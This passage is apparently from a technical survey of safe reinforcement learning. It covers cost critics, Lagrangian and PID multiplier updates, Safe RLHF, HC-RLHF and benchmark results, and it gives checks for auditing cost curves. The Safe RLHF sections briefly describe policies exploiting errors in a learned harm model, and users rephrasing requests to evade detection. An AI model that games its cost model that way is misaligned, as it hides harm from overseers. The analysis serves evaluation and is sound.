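Their own method, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost in states that resemble them. During training, the learner scales this addition up or down by comparing the critic's prediction with the costs of sampled trajectories. With this addition, the error approached zero. When they replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, performance fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises every prediction equally, so the wrong actions still have relatively low predicted costs, which may be why it did not help.

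In offline learning the agent has only a fixed dataset and can't collect new episodes until someone deploys the policy, so Guo and colleagues train the cost critic to err on the high side. They then use an upper-confidence estimate of cost to decide whether each update should raise reward, cut cost or balance the two. On four simulated running tasks with speed limits, the resulting policies used between 0% and 89% of the allowed cost. Guo and colleagues could measure this in a simulator, but a hospital or factory with only logged data would have to trust the estimate until the policy was in use.

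### When the critic overestimates

Minimisation pushes the cost estimate down, but other errors can push it up. SafeDreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts future observations, rewards and costs, and uses it to choose actions. Huang and colleagues set the cost limit to 2.0 on tasks where the agent sees only camera images, and the agents' measured cost ended up nearly zero.

They chose a limit of 2.0 instead of zero because the learned models predict a small positive cost even in safe states. The planner extends its predictions to a whole episode, and over 1,000 steps a false cost of 0.002 per step adds up to 2. With a limit of zero, every imagined trajectory might exceed it, and the planner would then become too cautious to learn the task.

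Their other experiments support this diagnosis. On tasks with simple numerical observations, they calculated the cost from the reconstructed observation instead of using the cost model, and a limit of zero worked. One version of SafeDreamer, which trains a policy on imagined trajectories instead of planning at every step, also worked with a limit of zero on some image tasks, but needed more data.

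If the estimated cost is about 2 and the true cost is about 0, then b(π) is about −2. This offset is specific to one set of trained models. An operator who uses the same limit of 2.0 with a more accurate cost model may get a true cost of 2.

The same system can also err in the other direction. The planner looks only 15 steps ahead, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may fail to avoid a hazard that must be detected more than 15 steps ahead. To correct this, they add a multiplier that responds to the cost of real episodes.

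### When the recorded cost is not the intended cost

Fresh episodes cannot reveal an error in the cost function itself. The robot in the earlier example puts route C's cost at 5 instead of 6, so its true average cost is 4.67 against a budget of 4. If the error comes from its sensor, the recorded average is (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 2 = 4, exactly the budget. A critic that predicts 4 therefore passes the comparison with fresh trips, and recording more trips would not expose the error.

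Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators report each step's cost without noise, and that real systems may not. They suggest judging a state by its expected cumulative cost, so that a single faulty reading matters less. This helps if the readings are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but not if the sensor always misses the same kind of event.

The problem is worse when a model trained on human judgements estimates the cost, because training the policy then selects for behaviour to which the model assigns a low cost. Some of that behaviour is harmless, but the rest is harmful and the model has underestimated its cost.

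### Safe RLHF and learned harm scores

The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences between pairs of responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues, has people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately so that the tension between the two goals doesn't confuse them. The helpfulness judgements are used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements a cost model. Training then uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise helpfulness while keeping the average cost score within a limit, usually zero.

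*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out how the cost model learns. For a prompt x, let y₁ be the response that people consider more harmful and y₂ the safer one. Each response also has a label s, which is 1 if people call it unsafe and −1 if they call it safe. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss for one pair is:

−log σ( c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ c(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ c(x, y₂) )

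The first term trains the model to rank the two responses. The other two train it to give unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores, so the limit of zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

During training, Dai and colleagues estimate the policy's cost with a moving average of the cost model's scores. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, does the same. Because the average comes from actual responses, the estimate used to update the multiplier has no minimisation bias from a critic, though it still has any errors the cost model makes.

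Some evaluations share this limitation. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human judgements about harmful responses, reports that Safe RLHF lowered Alpaca-7B's cost scores on prompts designed to provoke harm. The scores come from a fixed cost model. If training used the same model, as the description suggests, the result shows that training lowered the score, but another judge is needed to determine whether the responses became less harmful.

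Later methods mostly change the constraint or how they enforce it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the original constraint as an expected learned cost of at most d, so the limit applies to the cost model's output. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. It also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. A stricter constraint on the learned cost can prevent some failures, but it doesn't account for kinds of harm that the learned cost leaves out.

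### High-confidence safety tests

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into one set for training and another for a final test. In training, the average score plus a safety margin has to stay within the limit τ:

(average score) + K × (standard deviation of the scores) ≤ τ

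K is four times the usual t-test margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the test set. The margins are multiplied because training evaluates many candidate models on the same data, and one may look safe by luck.

The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores its m answers. HC-RLHF releases the model only if:

(average score) + t × (standard deviation) / √m ≤ τ

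Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the accepted probability of releasing an unsafe model. With 4,000 answers, a standard deviation of 5, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, the average score has to be about −0.1 or lower for the model to pass. If it fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the operator can go back to an earlier model.

A policy trained to sit exactly at a limit estimated from samples violates the true limit about half the time. HC-RLHF is designed to address this problem. In 30 trials with a small language model and a permitted failure rate of 10% (δ = 0.1), it never returned a model whose average score exceeded the limit. Thirty independent trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, but these trials were not fully independent because they drew their training data by resampling.

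Chittepu and colleagues also compared the two methods at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. They ran each case once, which they acknowledge is too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

The guarantee covers the average score, because the same cost model scores both the training and test data. In the stopwatch example, this is like testing the robot on new trips with its old sensor. The test limits the sampling error in J_rec(π) but doesn't check the gap between J_rec(π) and J_c(π). The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

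The limit itself is also hard to interpret, because they train the cost model only on comparisons, without the terms for safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues include. A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the training loss unchanged, but a policy with an average of −3 would then have an average of 2 and exceed a limit of zero. The comparisons therefore don't determine how much harm a score of zero represents. A limit of −12 is stricter than one of 0, but someone would have to label responses at both levels to find out how much less harm it allows.

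Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as a separate judge for part of their evaluation. GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of responses to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF better on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF better on 29, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in fifteen. The result is modest evidence that HC-RLHF is less harmful by a standard other than its own cost model. It cannot show that either model meets a limit, since a model can win most comparisons and still exceed the limit.

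### What independent labels can show

To measure the error in a cost function, people have to judge the trained policy's behaviour without seeing the recorded cost. Labels on the original training data are a poor substitute, because the policy may have moved towards behaviour that was rare in those data.

Comparing both costs on the same episodes is most efficient. The robot with the faulty sensor takes C on two thirds of trips, and its true cost per trip has a standard deviation of about 1.9. The stopwatch and sensor readings differ by 1 on every C trip and 0 on every B trip, so the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.47. Measuring the error from these differences takes a sixteenth as many timed trips as estimating the true average cost with the same precision. With 25 timed trips, the estimated error would typically be within 0.1 of the correct value of 0.67.

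For a language model, the sample should include responses that the cost model rates as safe. Checking only responses with high cost scores finds false alarms but misses the harmful responses that were scored too low, which are the ones that cause a violation. If people find no harm in a random sample of 300 low-scoring responses, the rate of harm among all such responses is below 1% with 95% confidence. A single harmful response in the sample would raise that bound to about 1.6%. Finding very rare harms takes a much larger sample or a deliberate search for failures, though a search can show that a harm exists but not how often it occurs.

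An auditor can also use labels to check what a score means. In Safe RLHF's loss, the terms for safe and unsafe labels fit σ(c) to the probability that people call a response unsafe. If the scores are accurate, people should call about half of the responses that score 0 unsafe, and about 5% of those that score −3. The ranking term also affects the scores, so these rates may not hold exactly, but an auditor can test them by grouping responses by score. A policy that spends its whole budget has an average score of zero. If every response scored exactly zero and the scores were accurate, people would call half of the responses unsafe. An operator who wants at most 1% unsafe responses would do better to limit that percentage directly and check it with human labels.

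The labels also contain errors. People disagree about what is harmful and overlook things, and a language model acting as judge may miss the same harms as the cost model. Labels also stop being an independent check once someone uses them to improve the cost model, because the next policy will train against the updated model. Each new round of training therefore needs newly labelled responses from the new policy.

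## Reading the cost curve of a trained agent

Operators often judge a safe-RL agent by a plot of its cost during training. The curve tends to level off close to the budget. The best permitted policy usually spends the whole budget, but the most common training method pushes the cost to the limit even when the policy is poor, so the leveling off doesn't show that the agent has found the best policy.

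### Where the multiplier can settle

Lagrangian methods alternate between two steps. They improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and then they adjust the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĵ_c − d))

The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier λ changes. λ rises while the estimated cost is above the budget d and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero. It therefore stops changing only when the estimated cost equals d, or when λ is zero and the estimated cost is at most d. If the agent would exceed the budget without a penalty, only the first case is possible. The update does not depend on the reward, so it holds the cost at d whether the policy's reward is high or low.

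The cost averages out to d even if λ never comes to rest. Over K updates in which λ stays above zero:

average of (Ĵ_c − d) = (λ_end − λ_start) / (ηK)

As long as λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as K grows. If λ sometimes hits zero, the average excess is at most the right-hand side. The formula also accounts for the delivery robot's early overspending of 50 minutes, which is the rise in its multiplier (0.5) divided by the step size (0.01).

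Suppose the robot never discovers route B. It chooses C while λ is below 1 and A while λ is above 1, because the two routes score equally when λ is 1. With a budget of 4, the multiplier hovers around 1 and the robot ends up with the same mixture of A and C as when it underestimated B's reward. It earns 8 instead of 9, but you can't tell from its average cost, which is exactly 4, that a better route exists.

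### Why the cost overshoots and oscillates

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the multiplier update as an integral controller, which sets its output by adding up all past errors. Here the error is the gap between cost and budget.

An integral controller reacts late. While the cost is above the limit, the multiplier λ keeps growing, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit. The penalty is then too high, so the cost keeps falling. λ starts to shrink only once the cost is below the limit, and by the time it is small enough to let the cost rise again, the cost is well under budget. The multiplier's curve therefore trails the cost curve by a quarter of a cycle, a pattern Stooke and colleagues saw in their training runs.

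A small model shows how large the swings are. Let x be the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, and suppose each extra unit of cost brings p units of reward, so that p is the correct multiplier. Training raises the cost when λ is below p and lowers it when λ is above p. With time in suitable units, and K_I as the step size of the multiplier:

dx/dt = p − λ  and  dλ/dt = K_I x

Together these give d²x/dt² = −K_I x, the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. If the cost reaches the limit while λ is still zero, the solution is:

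x = (p/√K_I) sin(√K_I t)  and  λ = p (1 − cos(√K_I t))

The multiplier swings between zero and twice its correct value forever. Multiplying K_I by 100 makes the swings in cost ten times smaller and ten times faster. Stooke and colleagues also found that raising K_I in simulated robots made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared.

Real training usually has some friction. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The small model has none because its reward and cost are linear. Expected totals in a CMDP are also linear in the occupancy measure, so any friction must come from something else, such as how a neural network's weights translate into behaviour.

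### What the PID terms change

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the controller. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

I ← max(0, I + Ĵ_c − d)

λ = max(0, K_P (Ĵ_c − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, recent rise in Ĵ_c))

The proportional term responds to the current excess, so it begins to relax the penalty as soon as the cost starts falling. In the small model it adds friction:

d²x/dt² = −K_P dx/dt − K_I x

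The oscillation disappears once K_P is at least 2√K_I. But the proportional term cannot replace the integral term. On its own, it produces a penalty only while the cost is over budget, so the cost would settle p/K_P above the budget. With p = 0.5 and K_P = 1, the cost would stay 0.5 units over budget.

The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. In the small model, this divides the rate of increase by 1 + K_D. The term is zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows a return to safety.

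The full controller's extra terms change how the cost approaches the limit d, but the cost can settle only at the same values as under the original update. When the cost is steady, the derivative term is zero, and the running sum I stays constant only if the cost equals d, or if I is zero and the cost is at most d.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They used four Safety Gym tasks with limits from 25 to 200 and averaged four runs per setting. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.25 or 1 reduced the total violation during training on all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. At higher values of K_I, the fast integral term dominated.

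A large K_I alone also kept the cost under control, but on a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, K_I = 0.1 made the penalty swing between extremes, and the final reward was lower. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the reward stayed high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the same task. The gains were chosen by hand, which the paper presents as a sign that the method is easy to use, though an operator with a new task would still have to find suitable values.

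### Final costs in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Ray and colleagues published the first large comparison with Safety Gym. They trained agents on 18 tasks with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, repeating each run with three random seeds. They also tested trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. Rewards and violations are relative to unconstrained PPO, so a violation of 0.5 means that half of PPO's excess cost remains.

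| Algorithm | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 0.78 | 0.593 |

The result contradicted CPO's original tests, where it kept to its cost limits better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO's updates, and infer that these tasks are harder than earlier ones. The way each method sets its penalty multiplier may also matter. CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method keeps increasing its multiplier for as long as the cost is too high. An error that recurs at every update can therefore persist in CPO, but the Lagrangian method's growing multiplier would correct for it.

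The violation score counts only cost above the limit, so an agent with a low score may be far below the limit, and it may also perform badly. On the six tasks with the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation of 0.021 and an average reward of 0.0. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk on those tasks, so the robot could earn reward, but the constrained agents learned almost nothing useful.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an expanded successor to Safety Gym, reports final cost as a multiple of the limit. Unconstrained PPO exceeded the limit on all 26 single-agent tasks in the main comparison. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost on these tasks ranged from 0.00 to 2.56 times the limit, so it does not always hover near the limit. It was within 20% of the limit on six tasks, more than 20% above it on six and more than 20% below it on 14.

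Some of this spread is noise, because each agent was evaluated only ten times per task and the navigation tasks have very random layouts. Unfinished training is another likely cause, because the averaging formula guarantees a cost near the limit only after many updates and doesn't guarantee anything about the policy at any single moment.

Ji and colleagues also compared how the methods behave during training. PPO-Lagrangian spent more time far above and far below the limit than CPO did. A PID version spent less time far above it than PPO-Lagrangian, with similar rewards. But smoother training does not guarantee that the final policy is within budget, since the PID version ended above the limit on 11 of the 26 tasks, against seven for PPO-Lagrangian.

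### The same cost with very different rewards

Two newer benchmarks provide more direct evidence that a policy's final cost reveals little about its quality. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks in the video game Doom, where the agent sees only the screen, and trained each agent for 500 million steps with five seeds.

On the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian and a PID version ended at similar costs but often with different rewards. In a task about descending a cave without getting hurt, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 147 at a cost of 45.0, while the PID version earned 232 at a cost of 43.9. In another, about shooting targets without hitting bystanders, PPO-Lagrangian earned 29 at a cost of 5.6, and the PID version earned 43 at a cost of 5.0. The PID version earned about 50% more reward in each task at a slightly lower cost, so PPO-Lagrangian's policies were clearly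 not optimal for the cost they incurred.

Another HASARD experiment supports this conclusion. Tomilin and colleagues normally give agents a reduced set of controls with at most 54 action combinations. They also trained PPO-Lagrangian with the game's full set, which has 864 combinations and two continuous controls for aiming. The extra controls let agents do the same things faster, so in principle the best possible reward should be at least as high. PPO-Lagrangian still met its budgets, but its reward fell from 147 to 41 in the cave and from 42 to 26 in a task that involves collecting items without touching lava.

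Not every method settled near the budget. In the cave, the TRPO versions of both methods finished with costs of about 300, compared with about 45 for the PPO versions.

The largest set of results comes from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks that runs on GPUs. Its speed made it practical to train seven safe-RL methods for 500 million steps with ten seeds each, under a cost limit of 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues also varied the training settings one at a time on three tasks, with three seeds per setting.

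In one of these tasks, a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. PPO-Lagrangian's results after 300 million steps included:

| Training setting | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for random exploration | 4.7 | 24.6 |
| Default settings | 25.3 | 24.6 |
| Learning rate doubled | 51.4 | 25.1 |
| Exploration bonus four times the default | 70.1 | 25.0 |
| Smaller limit on each policy change | 81.2 | 24.9 |

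The best setting earned 17 times as much reward as the worst, with almost the same cost, so an operator looking only at the cost curves could not tell these agents apart.

The final cost also stayed within 1.7 of the limit in all but two settings when PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS, a method that also adjusts a multiplier, were tested on the block-pushing task and a simpler navigation task. Both exceptions used the PID version, which ended at 21.1 without an exploration bonus and at 28.3 with a tenth of the default proportional gain. The higher cost may arise because the CRAX controller caps its integral term, and a capped integral can leave a lasting violation, much as a proportional term alone does. With three seeds, it may also be chance.

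On the third task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, PPO-Lagrangian's final costs were less regular, ranging from 22.3 to 32.0. In the main experiments on the easiest level, with ten seeds, PPO-Lagrangian finished close to 25 on only three of the eight tasks and well below it on the other five. On two of those five, even unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit, so the multiplier wasn't needed to limit the cost.

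### Checking which cost the curve shows

The averaging formula applies to Ĵ_c, the cost estimate that the update compares with the budget d. If the plot shows Ĵ_c, a long-run average near d confirms only that the multiplier has controlled the estimate. The true cost may still exceed d if a cost critic underestimates it.

Stooke and colleagues feed the controller the undiscounted costs of training episodes, which are free of critic error but still noisy. Each batch contains 13,312 steps, so about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps finish per update. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 20, the batch average would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 even if the policy did not change. A jagged curve may therefore reflect the small sample rather than changes in the agent's behaviour.

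Training episodes can also differ from evaluation episodes, because evaluation often switches off the random exploration that training requires. In CRAX, the default PPO-Lagrangian agent's cost on the block-pushing task was 25.2 in the three-seed experiment, which used training episodes, and 17.6 in the main experiment, which used ten seeds and 128 separate evaluation episodes. The choice of seeds or the type of episode could explain the gap. An operator should measure the cost with the policy acting exactly as it will in use.

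### Separating the average from the oscillation

An oscillating cost curve is below the limit for part of each cycle and above it for the rest, so an average over half a cycle can be badly misleading. If the training log includes λ, the operator can choose two moments at which λ had the same value. The averaging formula then shows that the estimate Ĵ_c averaged exactly d between those moments, provided λ never hit zero. If the measured cost over the same period averaged more than d, and the difference is too large to be noise, the estimate is biased.

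The size of the swings in cost needs a separate check. Ray and colleagues recommend judging a training run by its cost rate, the total cost divided by the total number of steps. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the target is 0.025. They acknowledge that a run with large swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one. The swings matter because an operator deploys the policy from one moment in training. If the cost swings between 15 and 35, a policy saved at the peak exceeds the budget by 10.

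Tomilin and colleagues observe something similar with PPO-Lagrangian on HASARD. Its costs stay close to the budgets overall, but the constant adjustment of the multiplier makes them fluctuate too much for the agent to stay within the budgets consistently.

Averaging over seeds can hide these swings. Suppose ten runs each swing 10 above and below the limit but peak at different times. The typical deviation from the limit is about 7 in any one run but only about 2.2 in the average of the ten, so the averaged curve looks nearly flat. Operators should therefore plot individual runs as well as the average.

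A final cost within budget can also hide violations from earlier in training. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues averaged the cost above budget over the whole run for four of the methods. When a simulated humanoid had to walk below a speed limit, all four finished within budget, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than the full budget on average. The PID version had smaller violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the budget, which supports the original claim for PID control.

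### Changing the budget

A more informative test is to retrain the agent with a different budget. If cost and reward both rise and fall with the budget, the budget is limiting that agent. If the cost doesn't change when the operator raises the budget, something else is keeping it at that level.

CRAX (Tomilin et al.) reports that PPO-Lagrangian, trained with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, adapted to all three across the paper's tasks, but the cost cannot have moved to the new limit every time. On a task where a humanoid must crouch under a low ceiling, PPO-Lagrangian's cost with a budget of 25 was only 6.4, which is already below 15. Staying within a budget of 15 on such a task is therefore no evidence that the limit had any effect.

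HASARD includes a similar experiment, with one budget above the default and one below. PPO-Lagrangian again kept to each limit and earned less reward under tighter limits, although on some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in budget.

Changing the budget during training also works, and it takes less compute than starting a new run. Stooke and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps on one navigation task, and from 50 to 100 on a task with buttons. The cost rose after the change, more gradually with the derivative term. However, the agent starts with behavior it learned under the old limit, so if it responds slowly, that may not be its final response.

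Comparing the rewards at three budgets also helps check whether the policies are optimal. Because the best achievable reward is concave in the budget, each extra unit of budget should add no more reward than the one before. In CRAX, tightening the budget by 10 lowered the reward by much more than loosening it by 10 raised it, which is consistent with concavity.

If reward instead rises faster as the budget grows, at least one of the policies is suboptimal. Suppose agents trained with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 each spend their whole budget and earn 10, 12 and 20. Tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose between the first and third agents gives an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 15. The middle agent earns only 12 at the same cost, so it cannot be optimal. Passing this check does not show that the policies are optimal, however. The robot that never discovered route B also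 passes, because it earns 4 + d for every budget d up to 6, and a straight line is concave.

### Estimating the multiplier from changes in reward

The same experiment gives an estimate of λ. If R(d) is the best reward at budget d, the true multiplier at d lies between two slopes:

(R(d + h) − R(d)) / h ≤ λ* ≤ (R(d) − R(d − h)) / h

For the delivery robot with a budget of 2 and h = 1, the two slopes are 0.5 and 2, which are the ends of the range of valid multipliers. If the agents' measured costs differ from their budgets, the operator should divide by the difference in measured cost.

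For a trained agent, the estimate reflects what the agent has learned rather than what is possible. The robot that has not learned route B gains 1 unit of reward for each extra unit of budget, but the true multiplier at a budget of 4 is 0.5. Its operator would therefore overestimate the value of a larger budget by a factor of two, when more exploration would help more.

Using the multiplier from the training log instead also has problems. In the small model of oscillation, λ swings between zero and twice its correct value, so its last value could be anywhere in that range, and only the average over full cycles is right. The multiplier may also be in different units from the reported results. CRAX, for example, scales rewards by 0.1 during training but reports them unscaled. Stooke and colleagues propose an optional rescaling that balances the influence of reward and cost, but it pushes the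 logged multiplier towards 1 regardless of the real trade-off.

Random variation between runs makes small shadow prices hard to detect. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that with ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5% either side of the average on the easiest tasks and about 30% on the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the simple navigation task was 34.3, so a 5% margin is about 1.7. If results at two budgets are equally noisy, the difference in reward between them has a margin of about 2.4. Unconstrained PPO earned only 2.3 more than PPO-Lagrangian on that task, at four times the cost, so changing the budget by 10 would be very unlikely to reveal a clear shadow price.

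Using only three seeds is even riskier. On the block-pushing and reaching tasks, the first few runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. An operator who stopped at three would have been too confident in any estimate of λ.

Comparing different algorithms can even give a negative estimate of the reward gained per extra unit of cost. On the second level of the same navigation task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6, while unconstrained PPO earned 30.0 at a cost of 97.3. Dividing the differences gives an estimate of -0.6. The best available reward can never fall when the budget rises, so the PPO agent must have been far from the highest reward it could have reached without a constraint. Its shortfall doesn't measure how much reward is given up for safety, and an operator who sees a negative estimate should look for a fault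 in training before changing the budget.

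## Explaining a policy that leaves budget unspent

Trained agents often finish below their cost limit. This may be because the best permitted policy also stays below the limit, or because training failed to find a policy that earns more reward by using more of the budget. The cost curve can look the same in both cases, so the operator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

The mixing proof gives a quick test of optimality. If a trained policy leaves budget unspent and the operator has another policy with a higher reward, the trained policy is not optimal, provided the operator allows randomising. The other policy either fits the budget or can be mixed with the trained one to use up the slack.

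In the hardest level of one CRAX task, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground, with a cost limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian finished with a reward of 0.0 and a cost of 1.4, while unconstrained PPO reached a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9. Using the PPO policy in about 17.5% of episodes and the PPO-Lagrangian policy in the rest would bring the average cost to 25 and the average reward to 2.7. This would be a poor way to run a robot, but it proves that leaving 23.6 of the budget unspent was not optimal. Failing to find a better policy, however, would not show that none exists.

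### When the best policy has slack

The policy with the highest reward may cost less than the budget. With a budget of 7, the delivery robot always takes route C and leaves 1 unspent. The operator can check for this by training without the constraint and measuring the cost, but a single run can mislead. Unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit on two of CRAX's eight tasks at the easiest level, and Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the limit is not binding there. In one of these tasks, a humanoid crouches under a low ceiling, and unconstrained soft actor-critic (SAC) exceeded the limit. If SAC also earned more reward, the limit may bind. In the other, a walking task with hazards along the path, a penalty method called P3O earned a reward of 9,137 and PPO earned 8,262, so PPO had not found the highest available reward. A safer check is to run several unconstrained algorithms and measure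 the cost of the one that earns the most reward.

A policy may leave budget unspent because another constraint binds first. When the robot's battery budget is 2.2, its average pavement cost is 2.8 against a budget of 4, and raising the pavement budget changes nothing. Raising the battery budget to 2.3 lets the robot take C on 30% of trips, and the pavement cost rises to 3.2. One can check for this by relaxing the other limits one at a time and seeing whether the unspent budget shrinks.

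The other constraint can be a stricter rule about the same hazard. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) trains agents to keep a safety function at or below zero at every step, instead of keeping an expected cost within a budget. Its agents finish with almost no cost. Their slack looks large next to that of agents trained on an average budget, but it results from the stricter rule and doesn't mean that training failed.

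Finally, the operator may allow only deterministic policies. With a budget of 4, the robot then takes B on every trip, leaves 2 unspent, and earns 1 unit less reward per trip than it would if it could randomise. Raising the budget to 5 changes nothing, but at 6 the robot switches to C, so its cost rises in jumps.

This loss is often small. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) studies agents that cannot observe their state directly, and notes that people often prefer deterministic policies in fields such as medicine. In the RockSample test problem, the deterministic policy came within 1% of the randomised policy's reward for at least 80% of the starting beliefs, though some other policies did substantially worse without randomising.

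The slack also tends to shrink as the agent gets more information. If half of the robot's trips are in the morning, it can take B in the morning and C in the afternoon, which costs exactly 4 on average without any randomness. Continuous observations can make randomising unnecessary, which is why *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) can consider only deterministic policies. In such tasks, a ban on randomising is unlikely to explain the slack.

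### Budgets of zero

If costs are never negative and the budget is 0, every feasible policy costs exactly 0. The constraint is therefore active for every feasible policy, good or bad, and Slater's condition fails because no policy costs less than the budget.

The usual multiplier update now adds η times the estimated cost, which is never negative, so the robot's λ can rise but never fall. If training pushes λ to 10, it stays there, even though the first unit of budget is worth only 2.

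A different approach suits this case better. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study agents that may suffer at most a fixed number of units of damage in a single run. They call a limit of zero the harshest case. Since damage cannot be negative, an average of zero means that damage has probability zero, and the constraint becomes a list of forbidden actions. The designer can build the list in three steps:

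1. Forbid every action that could cause damage immediately.
2. Forbid every action that could lead to a state in which all actions are forbidden.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the remaining actions then finds the best policy, with no multiplier. For the robot, the procedure removes B and C and leaves A. It considers only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are.

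Learning which transitions are possible is the hard part, because a finite dataset may not contain a rare but damaging one. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) constructs problems that don't satisfy Slater's condition, where no method that learns from data can ensure zero violation. An agent with a zero budget may therefore be infeasible even if it has never recorded any cost.

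### Overestimated costs

A learner that overestimates cost can leave part of the budget unspent. Suppose it estimates route C's cost at 12 instead of 6. With a budget of 4, the robot takes C on a fifth of its trips, so its true cost is 2.8 and its reward is 8.4. The estimated cost is exactly 4, so the budget looks fully spent in the training log. Running fresh episodes reveals the unspent budget if the error is in the critic, but if the recorded costs are themselves wrong, finding it requires measuring the costs independently.

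Some methods deliberately overestimate cost to stay safe while they explore. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent tracks its cost so far in the episode and switches to a known safe policy when that cost plus a pessimistic prediction of future cost would exceed the budget. According to the paper, the search can miss the optimum because it stays within the set of policies that the current model certifies as safe. If the robot never tries C, for instance, its cost estimate of 12 for C never improves. The paper's remedy is to enlarge the certified set by exploring specifically where doing so would make more policies provably safe.

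### A multiplier that is still falling

If the multiplier overshoots, the cost stays below the limit until the multiplier comes back down, and each update lowers it by only η times the slack. Suppose early training pushes the robot's multiplier to 3, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 0.01. The robot takes A for about 25 trips, until the multiplier falls to 2, and then takes B for about 75 trips, until it falls to 0.5. During those 75 trips the cost stays at 2, and an operator who sees only the cost curve could easily think training has finished.

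*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the multiplier for agents that adapt from one episode to the next without changing their network weights. The multiplier peaked within three episodes in the navigation and running tasks and around the tenth episode in a grid task, then declined slowly. Under the standard update, a long decline implies a long period with cost below the budget.

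The first thing to check is the training record of λ. If λ is still falling, more training may use up the remaining budget. If it has reached zero, it no longer affects the policy, and the slack must have another cause. Fan and colleagues point out that the standard update cannot push the cost any higher at that point, because λ cannot go below zero.

On the crouching task in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian probably left budget unspent both because the unconstrained policy was already within the limit and because training failed to find a better policy. PPO-Lagrangian got a reward of 2,793 at a cost of 6.4, while unconstrained PPO got 5,230 at a cost of 20.2, and the limit was 25. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at zero, and the policy's average cost never exceeded the limit during training. Unless individual batches went over, the multiplier would have stayed at zero, so the penalty probably doesn't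 explain the lower reward.

An operator can also fix λ at half its current value and continue training. Xiao and colleagues prove that lowering λ never lowers the cost if each policy is optimal for its own penalty. A rising cost therefore suggests that the penalty was keeping the cost down. If the cost falls by more than the noise, training is not finding the best policy for the penalty, and adjusting λ will not fix that.

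### Barriers and one-sided rules

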